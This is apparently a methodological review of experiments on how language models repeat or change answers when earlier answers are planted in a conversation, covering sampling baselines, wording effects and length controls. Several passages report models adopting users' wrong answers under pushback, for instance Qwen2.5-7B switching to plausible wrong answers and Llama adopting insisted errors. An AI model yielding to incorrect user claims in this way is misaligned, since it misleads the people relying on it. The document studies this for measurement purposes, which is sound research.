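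Luu and Stocker suggest that treating a judgment as settled may be rational when memory is unreliable. Their subjects gave the estimate two or three seconds after seeing the lines, and treating the judgment as settled kept them from contradicting themselves as their memory of the lines faded. This reason doesn't apply to Gemma, because the question remains in its input word for word. A reasoning model's situation can be closer to that of the subjects if the software removes its earlier reasoning and leaves only the answer. The answer may then be all that remains of a long calculation, and a model that keeps it may be relying on work that is no longer in its input.

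## How many flips come from sampling and hard questions?

In the latitude experiment of Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B changed about 12% of its answers even when those answers were hidden and it received no advice. Such changes happen on any question where a model's answer varies between samples. They do not depend on the earlier answer, so an experimenter has to subtract them before attributing the remaining flips to the history. On hard questions, a repeated error can instead look like an effect of the first, because a model that lacks the knowledge will be wrong both times.

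### Picking questions by one wrong answer

Suppose a model always gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets another 40 right half the time, and never gets the last 20 right. On a first pass it gets about 60 right and 40 wrong. The experimenter then asks the 40 failed questions again in a new conversation. About 20 of them are questions the model gets right half the time, so about 10 answers, a quarter of the errors, now come out right. These corrections come from sampling, since the first pass had no history either. The model is no more accurate than before, and a second pass over the other 60 questions would turn about 10 right answers wrong.

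Some flips are regression to the mean. Whether a single draw is right or wrong is partly luck, and that luck does not carry over to the next draw. Some questions picked because the model got them wrong will therefore be answered correctly on a second pass, and some picked because the model got them right will show harmful flips, whatever the history contains. Using one set of draws to pick the questions and a new set to measure fresh accuracy corrects for this.

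Nam and colleagues avoided this trap in their coding test, which used only problems that each model had failed at first. They compared accuracy after planted errors with accuracy in a separate baseline without errors, rather than with the failed attempts.

An experimenter can also keep only the questions the model gets wrong several times in a row. In the example, about 30 questions remain after two wrong draws, and the model gets 5 of them (17%) right on the third. About 21 remain after five wrong draws, and the model gets only 3% of those right on the sixth. The stricter rule removes most of the luck, but almost all the remaining questions are ones the model can never answer. A new conversation then corrects hardly any errors, because the model has no right answer for the history to suppress.

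### What an independent second answer would do

Take a question with two possible answers. In the fresh condition, the model gives one of them, the majority answer, with probability p, and the other, the minority answer, with probability 1 − p. The experimenter puts one of these answers in an assistant turn and asks again. If the model ignores it, the second answer is a new draw from the same distribution, so

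- chance that a minority answer changes = p
- chance that a majority answer changes = 1 − p
- chance that a randomly drawn answer changes = (1 − p) × p + p × (1 − p) = 2p(1 − p)

With p = 0.8, 100 first answers consist of about 80 majority answers and 20 minority answers. Redrawing changes 16 of each, or 32 in all. Suppose the model changes 4 of the 80 and 8 of the 20 when it can see its first answers. A redraw would have changed 80% of the minority answers, so the model changed them at half the expected rate, although 40% may look like healthy self-correction. It repeated 60% of them instead of the expected 20%, and this 40-point excess measures consistency pressure.

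A planted error is usually a minority answer, because experimenters prefer questions that the model can answer. If a model gets a question right 95% of the time but corrects a planted error only 70% of the time, it keeps far more errors than it would make on its own.

### How often models change answers without an objection

Huang and Zhang used this baseline in SycoLens, their protocol for replaying conversations. They gave the models 240 very short first-person stories and asked whether the narrator had acted wrongly or acceptably. Each model answered each question 21 times with no history, at the provider's default temperature. In one story, the narrator pours water on an open wound to clean it, and Claude Sonnet 5 answered "acceptable" every time. They then put one of each model's answers in an assistant turn and asked that model for a final answer, with no objection from the user.

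All eleven models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, changed their answers on the moral questions far less often than they would have if the second answer were a fresh sample. But the request for a final answer does not repeat the question, so a model may treat it as a request to restate its earlier answer. The wording may therefore account for some of this stability.

The researchers also planted minority answers. The table covers nine models and 321 model-question pairs in which the model had given a minority answer at least once. With two possible answers, a model either changes a minority answer or repeats it, so the shortfall in changes relative to the redraw baseline equals the excess repetition.

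| Minority answer in the assistant turn | Changed | Share of expected changes that remain | Excess repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redraw baseline | 79% | 1.00 | 0 points |
| Planted verdict alone | 42% | 0.53 | 37 points |
| Planted rationale of normal length | 31% | 0.40 | 48 points |
| Planted rationale twice as long | 29% | 0.37 | 50 points |
| The model's own minority answer | 33% | 0.42 | 46 points |

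A bare verdict thus accounts for most of the effect. A rationale adds about 10 points, and doubling its length adds hardly anything more.

Regression to the mean affects this table too, but it probably makes the excess repetition look smaller than it is. A question qualified only if at least one of its 21 draws was a minority answer. If the true minority rate is 5%, the average rate in qualifying samples is 7.6%, so the real redraw rate is probably somewhat above 79%.

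Over all 240 questions, the models made 75% to 88% of the expected changes. On most of these questions a model had given the same answer in all 21 draws, so a redraw would have reversed almost every planted minority answer, and the models did reverse most of them. These results rule out the idea that a model keeps the planted answer in a fixed share of conversations and ignores it in the rest, because it would then make about the same share of the expected changes on every question. The results fit better if planting an answer multiplies the odds of that answer by a roughly constant factor. A rise from 21% to 58% multiplies the odds by about five, but the same factor raises a 1% answer only to 5%. Kumaran and colleagues found a factor of about four for a visible answer on a different task.

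Averaged over nine models, as in the table, the model's own minority answers and the rationales it wrote on request have nearly the same effect, but the difference between the two effects ranges from about −39 to +36 points across individual models.

The second set of questions has right answers. A short program repeatedly adds one counter to another or subtracts it, and the model must say whether the result is above or below a threshold after a certain number of rounds. Six models took this test. On the longest runs used for each model, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed at most 1.1% of their answers, although redraws would have changed 27% to 41%.

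Claude Haiku 4.5 was the main exception. Up to 26% of its answers changed without any objection, and a study that did not subtract these changes would count them as effects of what the user said. Its minority answers changed 27 points more often than its majority answers. If Haiku had drawn each new answer independently of its earlier one, the expected gap would be p − (1 − p), where p is the probability of the majority answer, or 60 points when p is 0.8. The smaller gap suggests that Haiku's earlier answers still had some influence on its later ones, but less than in the other models. The estimate is uncertain because it rests on five program lengths, and treating these as five observations gives an interval from 1 to 62 points.

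At the other extreme, GPT-6 Astra, which answered only the moral questions, never changed a majority answer in the control runs. It changed a minority answer once in 1,100 replays, which include runs where the user agreed with the answer or stated the opposite opinion. But its reasoning cannot be turned off, and Huang and Zhang attached the original record of that reasoning to most replays, so the model usually had more information than its visible answer alone.

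On the counter problems, the researchers also planted wrong answers with and without working. Without an objection, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 11.3% of the answers that gave only a wrong value and verdict, and 0.3% of those that also included a full derivation containing one slip. Both kinds of answer were planted on the same 19 problems, so question difficulty cannot explain the difference. Haiku corrected 41% of the wrong values that came without working.

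### Repeated errors on mathematics and coding problems

When a problem has many possible wrong answers, the baseline has to be the probability that a fresh answer makes the same error as the one in the conversation. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* provides this comparison. The researchers showed a model its previous wrong answer, asked it to look for mistakes and give a corrected answer, and checked whether it repeated the error. They calculated the baseline from 24 independent answers to each problem. Two wrong programs count as the same error if they produce the same test feedback, and two wrong mathematics solutions count as the same error if their final answers match.

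The earlier section on planted answers did not establish how much of the repetition in this experiment would have happened anyway. The baseline measures this for each of the two models on three benchmarks: MATH-500 (mathematics), LiveCodeBench and MBPP+ (both coding).

| Model and benchmark | Repeated the error | Independent answers with that error | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 73.4% | 17.3% | 4.24 | 56 points |
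| Qwen3-8B, LiveCodeBench | 66.8% | 30.2% | 2.21 | 37 points |
| Qwen3-8B, MBPP+ | 85.0% | 38.1% | 2.23 | 47 points |
| Olmo-3-7B, MATH-500 | 65.0% | 23.8% | 2.73 | 41 points |
| Olmo-3-7B, LiveCodeBench | 47.1% | 10.5% | 4.47 | 37 points |
| Olmo-3-7B, MBPP+ | 78.9% | 44.8% | 1.76 | 34 points |

On average, the models repeated the error 69% of the time, compared with 27% in independent answers. Roughly two fifths of the repeats would therefore have occurred without the earlier answer, and the rest are excess repetition. The 69% is higher than the 62.8% given earlier because it counts every attempt equally, which gives more weight to problems on which a model got stuck.

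The ratio can vary widely even when the difference barely changes. Olmo-3-7B has the highest ratio in the table on LiveCodeBench and the lowest on MBPP+, but the differences are 37 and 34 points. The ratio is high on LiveCodeBench mainly because the same error is rare in independent answers.

The request to look for mistakes probably reduced repetition, so simply repeating the question might have produced more. Telling the models that their answer was wrong did not always bring repetition down to the baseline either. With feedback, the ratios ranged from 0.95 to 3.67, and only Olmo-3-7B on MBPP+ repeated errors less often than independent sampling would. On MATH-500, where the models were told only that their answer was wrong, Qwen3-8B repeated the wrong answer 61% of the time, against a baseline of 17%.

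### A measure of how undecided a model is

Researchers often say that models are more easily influenced on difficult questions. "Difficult" can mean that people find a question hard, that most models get it wrong, or that this model's answers vary. Only the last of these determines how many changes to expect from sampling. Huang and Zhang measure it with boundary proximity:

u = 1 − |2p − 1|

Here p is the share of fresh answers that choose one of the two options, and u is the same whichever option is used. The value of u is 0 if all the answers agree and 1 if they split evenly. For example, 17 answers of "acceptable" and 4 of "wrong" give a u of 0.38.

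The majority answer's share is p = 1 − u/2, so a redraw changes a minority answer with probability 1 − u/2 and a majority answer with probability u/2. Two questions with the same u have the same redraw baseline, even if one is about ethics and the other about arithmetic.

A model can get a question wrong and still have a low u. If it gives the same wrong answer 21 times out of 21, its u and accuracy are both 0. Sampling would cause almost no flips on such a question, even though it is hard for the model. The self-consistent errors in *Too Consistent to Detect* are of this kind.

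The measure is also specific to each model. In Huang and Zhang's data, the share of draws on each side correlated strongly between models, with a median correlation of 0.92. But whether a question fell near the boundary, defined as a u of at least 0.35, correlated only weakly between models, with a median of 0.25. A list of difficult questions compiled with one model is therefore a poor guide to where another model's answers will vary.

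A finite number of draws limits the precision of u. If the true minority rate is 13%, there is still about a 5% chance that all 21 draws will agree (0.87²¹ ≈ 0.05), so a question with a measured u of 0 may produce some flips by sampling alone. The order of the options matters too, since listing a model's preferred verdict first made its answers 8.7 points more consistent. With more than two possible answers, the formula no longer applies directly, and the probability of the planted answer in the fresh condition is more useful.

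### Does knowing the answer protect a model?

Planted errors might do the most damage on questions that a model finds hard and little on questions it reliably gets right. Nam and colleagues tested this by sampling answers to each question 50 times with and without planted errors. They calculated the Spearman correlation between the two sets of accuracies, which compares how the questions rank in each. The correlation would be close to 1 if the planted errors had no effect.

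For seven open-weight models on 50 GPQA questions, the correlation after two planted copies ranged from 0.23 to 0.47 and averaged 0.37. The average fell to 0.20 after ten copies. High accuracy in the fresh condition therefore gave only weak protection. On spatial reasoning after two copies, the correlation was 0.13 for GPT-4.1, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The description of the correlations as low therefore does not fit Gemini.

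These numbers have two weaknesses as evidence about difficulty. When a model repeats planted errors on nearly every question, its accuracy is close to zero throughout and varies too little to rank the questions, so the correlation would fall even if harder questions were somewhat more vulnerable. In the spatial test, the random numbers planted on problems that a model always solved were probably easier to reject than its typical mistakes. This would help keep accuracy high on those problems and raise the correlation.

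In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B 200 trivia questions, and it answered 81 wrong. Tran then asked it to answer those 81 again, changing an answer only if it was sure it had made a mistake, and all 81 stayed wrong. The model also corrected none of them when given only the original question in a new chat. When Tran kept asking in the old conversation, it had corrected three by the tenth turn.

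The new chat corrected none of the model's errors. It should have corrected some if the first conversation had been suppressing right answers, so the earlier answers were not causing the errors. Most likely, the model didn't know the right answers. Replications gave similar results. A new chat corrected 5% of 230 errors from the same model on a larger set of questions, and almost none of the errors from Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-32B.

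When the user supplied the correct answer, Qwen2.5-7B switched to it for 75% to 95% of its 81 errors, depending on the phrasing. But it also switched to a plausible wrong answer from the user on 77 of the 119 questions it had first answered correctly. Because the model often adopted the user's answer whether it was right or wrong, its corrections are not evidence that it had the correct answers all along.

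The two studies are compatible because they tested different kinds of questions. Nam and colleagues planted errors partly on questions that a model could answer, where the history could suppress a correct answer. Tran kept only questions that the model had just failed with no history, so for most of them the model had no correct answer to recover.

### Temperature zero

Tran used greedy decoding, which makes the result of zero out of 81 much less surprising. The new chat gave the model the same input it had received at the start, so it should produce the same wrong answer. If the correct answer had a probability of 40% and the wrong one 60%, a sampled answer would have a good chance of being correct, but greedy decoding would produce the wrong one every time. The experiment shows that the errors were the model's preferred answers in the fresh condition. Repeated sampling would be needed to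 find out how many of the correct answers were almost as likely as the wrong ones and how many were very unlikely.

Greedy decoding removes the same information from the redraw baseline. An answer with a probability of 40% never appears, so p looks like 1 and u looks like 0, even though u is 0.8. The baseline then predicts no changes, and an experimenter may interpret every repeated error as persistence.

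Runs at temperature zero still differ in practice. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) separates the randomness that sampling adds on purpose from the randomness of the computing system, and temperature zero removes only the first. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that commercial APIs are not deterministic even with greedy decoding. The lab's main explanation, quoted by software developer Simon Willison, is that the number of requests a server processes together varies with its load. The size of this batch can change the order of the arithmetic, which can change the rounding. If two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny difference is enough to reverse their ranking, and the rest of the reply may then differ too.

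*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested four models twice, with greedy decoding and identical settings, on 6,596 differently worded versions of 902 school mathematics problems. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of the results changed from right to wrong or the reverse, about equally in both directions. That is roughly 0.6% to 1.2% in each direction, so this noise alone could explain a greedy experiment in which 1% of all results are harmful flips and 1% are beneficial ones, but not one with 10% harmful flips and 1% beneficial ones.

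According to *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, the remaining variation occurs on the few items where a model gives two options nearly equal probability. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities on several kinds of processor and with several batch sizes, and found that the variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Questions with a high u are thus the most likely to flip from rounding as well as from sampling.

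A result labeled "temperature 0" may not come from greedy decoding. M-GATE's tables list some reasoning models in the temperature-zero column with an asterisk, although these models do not accept that setting and ran at their default temperature.

### A sampling plan

The following plan for 200 questions keeps selection, sampling and difficulty apart. It uses the temperature at which people normally run the model.

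1. Ask each question 20 times with no history, in the wording of the later test. For multiple-choice questions, reverse the order of the options in half the runs. Use these answers to estimate how undecided the model is and to choose the planted error w, which is its most common wrong answer. If it makes no mistakes, plant a wrong option at random and analyze these questions separately.
2. Ask each question another 20 times with no history. Only these answers count toward the fresh accuracy and the fresh rate of w. The first 20 would overstate the rate of w, because w was chosen for appearing often in them.
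3. Plant w in an assistant turn and ask 20 times. Do the same with a matched control.
4. Send the requests for all conditions in mixed order over the same period. Huang and Zhang had to collect some results again after one model's answers to identical inputs shifted by 29 points.
5. For each question, subtract the fresh rate of w from its rate in the history condition, then average the differences. Report them separately for questions on which w was absent, rare or common in the first 20 answers.
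6. Run the fresh condition twice at temperature zero to see how many results change through rounding alone.

Steps 1 to 3 take 16,000 requests, and step 6 adds 400. If w appears in 20% of fresh answers and 50% of answers after planting, and the effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of 30 points, the 95% interval for the average effect is about ±5 points. With only one answer per question in each condition, it would be about ±10. Keeping the original number of test answers but using only 50 questions, with 80 answers per question in each condition, would give ±9, so extra requests are better used on new questions than on more answers to old ones.

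## How much depends on the wording of the second question?

Asking a question again can hint that the first answer was wrong, and some follow-ups suggest it openly. If an experiment compares a fresh question with "Are you sure?" asked after a planted answer, it changes both the conversation history and what the model is asked.

| Way of asking again | What it adds besides the history | Counterpart in the fresh condition |
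|---|---|---|
| The identical question | A possible hint of dissatisfaction, and an exact pattern to continue | The question itself |
| A paraphrase | A wording that the model may answer differently anyway | The same paraphrase |
| "Think again" or "Are you sure?" | A suggestion that the answer is wrong, often without restating the question | None |
| "Disregard any prior claims" | A command that counts against whatever the history contains | The same words, with nothing to disregard |

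Each wording needs its own fresh run, even when the change looks harmless. Dutta and colleagues asked three models 115 questions with no history, and the models got 108 right in the original wording and 101 in a paraphrase. If the researchers had used the original wording in the fresh condition and the paraphrase in the conversation, this drop of 6 percentage points would have looked like an effect of the history.

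One of their models, R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, is a more extreme case. It answered eight questions correctly when the message contained only the question. When the researchers added "Answer independently from your own knowledge", still with no history, it failed all eight in each of three runs. Some of these failures may be due to format. In the original run, three of the eight replies gave the right answer in a full sentence, but the scoring program accepted only a short value. The researchers picked these questions because the model had failed them before, so these results don't give a general failure rate.

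A request can also discourage changes. Tran's instruction to change an answer only if sure of a mistake gives a model reason to keep its answer even without consistency pressure. In another condition, the user said the answer was correct and asked for it again, which also produced almost no corrections. Simply saying the answer was wrong made right answers more likely to change but also led to very few corrections.

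### "Think again" compared with plain repetition

*Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) tested models by asking multiple-choice questions and then sending the same short prompt nine times. The table shows accuracy on 2,985 mathematics word problems at the initial answer and at the worst later turn.

| Model | "Think again" | "Are you sure?" | "You are wrong" |
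|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 40.7% → 30.1% | 41.4% → 36.4% | 41.0% → 29.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 30.3% → 24.6% | 31.6% → 26.8% | 31.5% → 19.1% |

Picking the worst turn exaggerates the drop a little. But when the researchers repeated 500 of the questions to Gemini nine times without any such prompt, its accuracy varied by only 0.2 to 2.8 points, so most of the loss seems to come from the prompts and not from the growing history. This control restates the question each time, though, which the short prompts do not, and its results cover only accuracy, not changes of answer.

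He and colleagues also estimate each model's accuracy after very many turns. If h is the share of right answers that turn wrong at each turn and b is the share of wrong answers that turn right, this long-run accuracy is b ÷ (b + h). By this measure, "Are you sure?" is the most damaging prompt for Gemini, with a fall of 15.6 points, although it did the least damage within ten turns. This can happen if changes are rare but mostly harmful. For example, if h is 2% and b is 0.7%, accuracy falls from 41% to only about 38% after nine turns, but eventually approaches 26%.

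A second experiment added a reworded question to each prompt, as in "Think again. Think about it this way:". Gemini's average long-run loss was 4.0 points with the rewording and 12.0 without it. He et al. conclude that models handle reworded questions better than simple follow-ups. However, both versions contain the prompt, and no run used the reworded question alone, so the effect of rewording alone is unknown. The rewordings also go beyond paraphrase. In the sample item, Mark's six flower pots become Samantha's six picture frames, with the same prices. A model may treat that as a new problem, which would weaken any influence from its earlier answer.

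The choice of prompt still mattered a lot when a rewording followed it. Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 81.6% to 72.5% after "Think again" and from 80.4% to 50.0% after "You are wrong".

### Old errors and new errors

Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, sorted second answers into correct answers, old errors and new errors. They gave five models 2,511 solvable mathematics problems and 2,600 unsolvable ones, then replayed each conversation with one of three follow-ups:

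- "Are you sure?"
- "Are you sure that [the model's answer] is correct?"
- "Shouldn't it be 36?"

They used 36 for every problem because it was not the right answer to any of them.

On the solvable problems, GPT-4o kept more than 99% of its right answers after every follow-up and repeated 72% to 73% of its wrong ones exactly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 98% of its right answers. It repeated 57% to 59% of its errors, corrected 12% to 24%, and replaced the remaining 20% to 29% with new errors. The figures for Claude's errors are imprecise because it made only about 50, so a single answer changes them by about 2 points.

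Mistral 7B's answers depended most on the wording. It kept 63.8% of its right answers after "Are you sure?" but 92.2% when the follow-up quoted the answer. It also corrected 62.1% of its wrong answers when they were quoted, its highest rate for any wording, so quoting did not simply make it less likely to change its answers. Perhaps the quoted answer gave Mistral something definite to check. After "Shouldn't it be 36?", it replaced 78.9% of its wrong answers with different wrong answers.

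The study's results for Mistral and the DeepSeek model call for some caution. The appendix lists their overall accuracy after the follow-ups as 40% and 37%, but the shares of right answers they kept imply an accuracy of at least 59% for both.

Lachenmaier and colleagues did not ask the questions again in fresh conversations, so GPT-4o's 72% repeat rate has no baseline. The number of copies of the old answer in the conversation also varies between their follow-ups. In Gumaan's tests on small models, quoting a failed command back to the model made it slightly more likely to issue the command again, while rewriting the error message had almost no effect.

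### The same final question after four histories

Dutta and colleagues also ran a test in which the final message stays the same and only the history changes. They started with 1,500 factual questions and, for each model, kept only those it answered correctly in both the original wording and a paraphrase. A scripted user then insisted on a particular wrong answer for up to four turns. The user began with a flat contradiction, ended with an appeal to a trusted reference, and stopped early if the model adopted the wrong answer.

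In the main study, the final message differed between conditions. Within the conversation, it was an instruction to set aside the user's claims and answer the original question again. In the fresh context, it was the question with a request for an independent answer. Llama 3.2 3B got 24 of 300 right in the conversation and 267 of 300 in the fresh context, and the difference in wording may account for some of that 81-percentage-point gap.

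A follow-up removed this problem. Every final message repeated the question and added "Answer now from your own knowledge, disregarding any prior claims." The table shows how many answers were correct.

| History before the final message | Llama 3.2 3B (46 cases) | Qwen 3.5 4B (31 cases) | DeepSeek-R1 8B (34 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 29 | 32 |
| The question and a neutral placeholder | 42 | 30 | 33 |
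| The question and the model's original right answer | 32 | 31 | 34 |
| The full conversation | 16 | 27 | 30 |

Compared with the neutral placeholder "I have noted the question," the full conversation lowered Llama's accuracy by 56.5 points, with a 95% interval from 43.5 to 69.6. The drop was 9.7 points for Qwen (0.0 to 22.6) and 8.8 for DeepSeek (from a gain of 2.9 to a loss of 20.6). Only Llama's drop remains statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. With so few cases, the effect on the other two models could be moderate or zero.

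Even Llama's drop does not measure consistency pressure, because the full conversation contains both the user's insistence and the assistant's wrong answer. Llama gave the user's wrong answer in 17 of the 46 cases, and it could have come from either the user's messages or the assistant's earlier reply.

An earlier run on 126 conversations with five models gives some evidence of how much the assistant's own wrong answer matters. The models answered correctly 68 times with the full conversation, 78 times when the researchers replaced the user's last message with neutral text but kept the assistant's wrong answer, and 96 times when they deleted both messages. Removing the wrong answer seems to have helped more than removing the user's last message, though deletion also shortened the conversation. These numbers are not very stable. Llama's score with the full conversation was 7 of 46 in this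 run and 16 of 46 in the follow-up, and the researchers could not establish why.

Another test used 167 saved conversations and varied whether the assistant turn stated the wrong answer as its own or quoted it as an unverified claim. The difference was equivalent to zero within a margin of 10 points. This puts a bound on the effect of endorsing the wrong answer, but the test couldn't measure the effect of including it in the assistant turn, because both versions did.

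### When the instruction acts on the history

Llama did worse after its own right answer (32 of 46) than with no history (41 of 46). It gave the user's wrong answer in only one of the 14 failures after a right answer; in the others it abstained, hedged or said something else. One explanation is that Llama took "disregarding any prior claims" as an instruction to disregard a correct claim. The instruction would then have nothing to act on in a fresh context, help after a wrong answer and hurt after a right one. The 20-point difference is not statistically significant after correction (p = 0.11), so this remains a possibility.

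Such instructions may also have no effect. When Gumaan told small models not to repeat a call that had already failed, the probability of that call changed by a factor of about 1.07, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.23.

The wording of the user's earlier contradiction, which produces the error, matters as well. Dutta and colleagues compared a standard contradiction with twelve alternatives by two writers, ranging from "I might be misremembering" to an appeal to an official source. On average, the alternatives lowered the rate at which models adopted the wrong answer by 13 points for Qwen 3.5 4B, 22 for Llama 3.2 3B and 29 for DeepSeek-R1 8B. For Qwen, the rates for individual alternatives ranged from 22 points below the standard wording to 8 above it. The alternatives did not vary the request that follows the error.

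The researchers then repeated the question in its original wording or as a paraphrase. After these adoptions, DeepSeek answered 45 of 50 correctly in the original wording and 32 of 50 in the paraphrase. Qwen went from 43 of 60 in the original wording to 38 of 60 in the paraphrase, and Llama from 1 of 70 to 11 of 70. The paraphrase appeared to help Llama and hurt the other two, but none of the differences remains significant after correction, and many of the conversations share a question. The fresh run used only the original wording, so the data cannot show whether a paraphrase changes the effect of the history or just the difficulty of the question.

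### Free replies, yes/no and lettered choices

The requested answer format can change a result even when the question's meaning stays the same. Huang and Zhang asked for the second verdict on their moral stories in three ways: a free reply ending in a fixed verdict line, a yes/no answer, or a choice between two lettered options. They then ranked ten models by how much a user's objection shifted their verdicts.

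When the user stated an opposing opinion, the three formats gave similar rankings, with average correlations between 0.78 and 0.93. When the user disputed the answer without offering another, the correlations were only 0.30 to 0.63. The size of the effect also varied by format. "I don't think your answer is right" raised Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of changed answers by 21.7 points in free replies and 4.2 points in yes/no answers.

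Yes/no questions have a bias of their own. A consistent model that considers an action acceptable says "no" to "Was it wrong?" and "yes" to "Was it acceptable?". Huang and Zhang define the bias as

P(yes | "wrong?") + P(yes | "acceptable?") − 1

This measure is 0 for a consistent model and negative for one that leans toward "no". Without an objection, it stayed within 6.6 points of 0. Objections mostly shifted it toward "no", by up to 26.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

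The same bias could be mistaken for consistency pressure. Suppose the planted verdict is "acceptable" and a model would repeat it 70% of the time without the bias, but the bias makes it 10 points more likely to answer "no" to either phrasing. The model then appears to repeat the verdict 80% of the time when asked whether the action was wrong, but only 60% of the time when asked whether it was acceptable. Averaging the two rates recovers the 70%, provided neither is so close to 0% or 100% that the bias can't shift it by the full 10 points.

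The position of a format instruction can matter as much as its content. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) moved an instruction to answer with only a letter out of the user's objection and into the original question. After this change, on the same 36 items, Qwen2.5-3B gave in to the objection 19.0 points more often, and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often. The two instructions were worded differently, so position may not explain the whole difference.

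### Crossing wording with history

To separate the two influences, an experimenter can ask every question in each wording, both with and without the earlier answer. Let r₁ and r₂ be two wordings, w the planted answer and c the history. The excess repetition under wording r is

E(r) = P(w | c, r) − P(w | r)

and the interaction is E(r₂) − E(r₁). Suppose the results are these:

| Wording | Fresh rate of w | Rate of w after planting | Excess repetition |
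|---|---|---|---|
| The identical question | 10% | 50% | 40 points |
| The question and "disregard any prior claims" | 14% | 29% | 15 points |

The interaction is −25 points, so the instruction removes more than half of the excess repetition. An experimenter who ran only the plain fresh question and the history with the instruction would get 29% − 10% = 19 points, which does not match the excess repetition under either wording.

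"Are you sure?" can't be asked fresh because it refers to an earlier answer, but an experimenter can plant two different wrong answers, w and v, in separate runs and ask it after each. The rate at which the model answers w after a planted w, minus the rate at which it answers w after a planted v, measures how much the content of the earlier answer matters. It does not measure how far either planted answer moves the model from its fresh behavior.

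The SycEval benchmark compares objections made before the model answers with objections made afterward. In its milder versions, only the earlier objection named a wrong answer, so timing and wording changed together. Gupta and colleagues added a later objection that also named one. Naming an answer raised the share of replies that adopted it by 14 to 49 percentage points across five combinations of model and task. When both objections named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of the five combinations.

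Studies should report all four rates alongside the interaction, because its apparent size depends on whether the effects are compared as differences or as ratios. *Position Matters More Than Channel* reports all four for wrong advice given with or without a false rationale. When the model's earlier answer was out of view, the advice turned 27.6% of right answers wrong without the rationale and 40.2% with it. When the earlier answer was in view, the rates were 1.9% and 20.5%. The rationale therefore added 13 points with the earlier answer out of view and 19 with it in view, a modest interaction of 6 points, but it multiplied the rate by 1.5 in the first case and by 11 in the second.

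An interaction is also harder to measure than a single effect because it combines the uncertainty of two differences. If 200 questions give an interval of ±5 points for excess repetition under each wording, and the two effects vary independently between questions, the interval for the interaction is about ±7. Narrowing it to ±5 takes about 400 questions.

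## Is the effect due to the earlier answer or to a longer conversation?

Besides the earlier answer, the history condition adds length, extra turns and a topic already under discussion. Each of the usual controls removes a different part of this difference.

| Control run | What it shares with the history condition | What the difference between the two runs measures |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the whole earlier exchange | The question | Length, turns, topic and answer together |
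| Put a neutral placeholder where the answer stood | The turns and the user's messages | The answer and its length |
| Put filler of the same length there | The turns, the user's messages and the length | The content of the answer |
| Put a correct answer there | The turns, the length, the topic and the format | A wrong answer compared with a right one |

Suppose the planted answer is a paragraph arguing that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the model then answers "Sydney" 30% of the time. It gives that answer 4% of the time in the fresh condition, 5% after a placeholder and 7% after filler as long as the paragraph. Of the 26-point increase, the extra turns account for 1 point, the length for 2 and the content of the paragraph for 23. After a similar paragraph arguing for Canberra, the model might answer "Sydney" only 1% of the time. The 29-point gap between the two planted paragraphs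 is larger than the effect of the Sydney paragraph alone, because the Canberra paragraph makes the model less likely to answer "Sydney".

Deleting only the assistant turn also changes the conversation's format, because it leaves two user messages in a row. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark for long conversations, keeps empty assistant turns where a provider accepts them and drops them where it doesn't, so different models get slightly different inputs. A placeholder in the assistant turn avoids this problem, and in tests by Dutta and colleagues it left accuracy almost unchanged.

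### Choosing a filler

Long inputs can lower accuracy even when nothing in them is misleading. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested this by placing masked tokens between the evidence and the question. The model could not read these tokens, but they still moved the question further from the evidence. With 30,000 masked tokens, the performance of Llama 3 and Mistral models fell by at least 7.9%.

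*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) argues that length does not explain the drop in accuracy when filler is masked, because masking creates gaps in the input that do not occur in training. In a retrieval test with 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, accuracy was 96% to 99% when the filler was visible to the model and 48% to 54% when it was masked. Visible filler can also lower accuracy. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral filler and 36.0% with 4,096 tokens of blank space. With 2,048 tokens of blank space, there was no similar drop.

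Short fillers can also differ in their effects. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) gives a model worked solutions to school mathematics problems and changes only the last sentence, which states the answer. Accuracy was 95% with the original sentence, but 61%, 70% and 75% with three different neutral sentences in its place. An experiment with a single filler cannot detect such a difference. In another run, the last sentence stated a wrong answer, and the model adopted it on 32 of 100 problems. The model never gave that answer when a neutral sentence was in the same position, so the position alone did not cause the error.

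Planted answers are rarely longer than a paragraph, so length probably doesn't explain results like those of Nam and colleagues. It is a more serious concern in long conversations about code. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025) includes two controls for it. Models performed about as well after long exchanges on unrelated tasks as they did with a single message. Listing all the steps of a task in a single message lowered their performance somewhat, but much less than working through the steps over several turns. Length and complicated instructions therefore don't explain most of the drop. However, the unrelated exchanges differ from the real ones in both topic and answers, so they can't separate their effects.

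### Conversations replayed with "Acknowledged"

In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the content of the assistant's replies from thousands of recorded conversations. They used 627 tasks of six kinds: function calls (which they call Actions), code, database queries, school mathematics, descriptions of data tables, and summaries. A simulated user revealed each task piece by piece, and the model replied after every piece. The five models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B, all at temperature zero. They scored on average between 0.14 and 0.22 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than when they received the whole task in one message.

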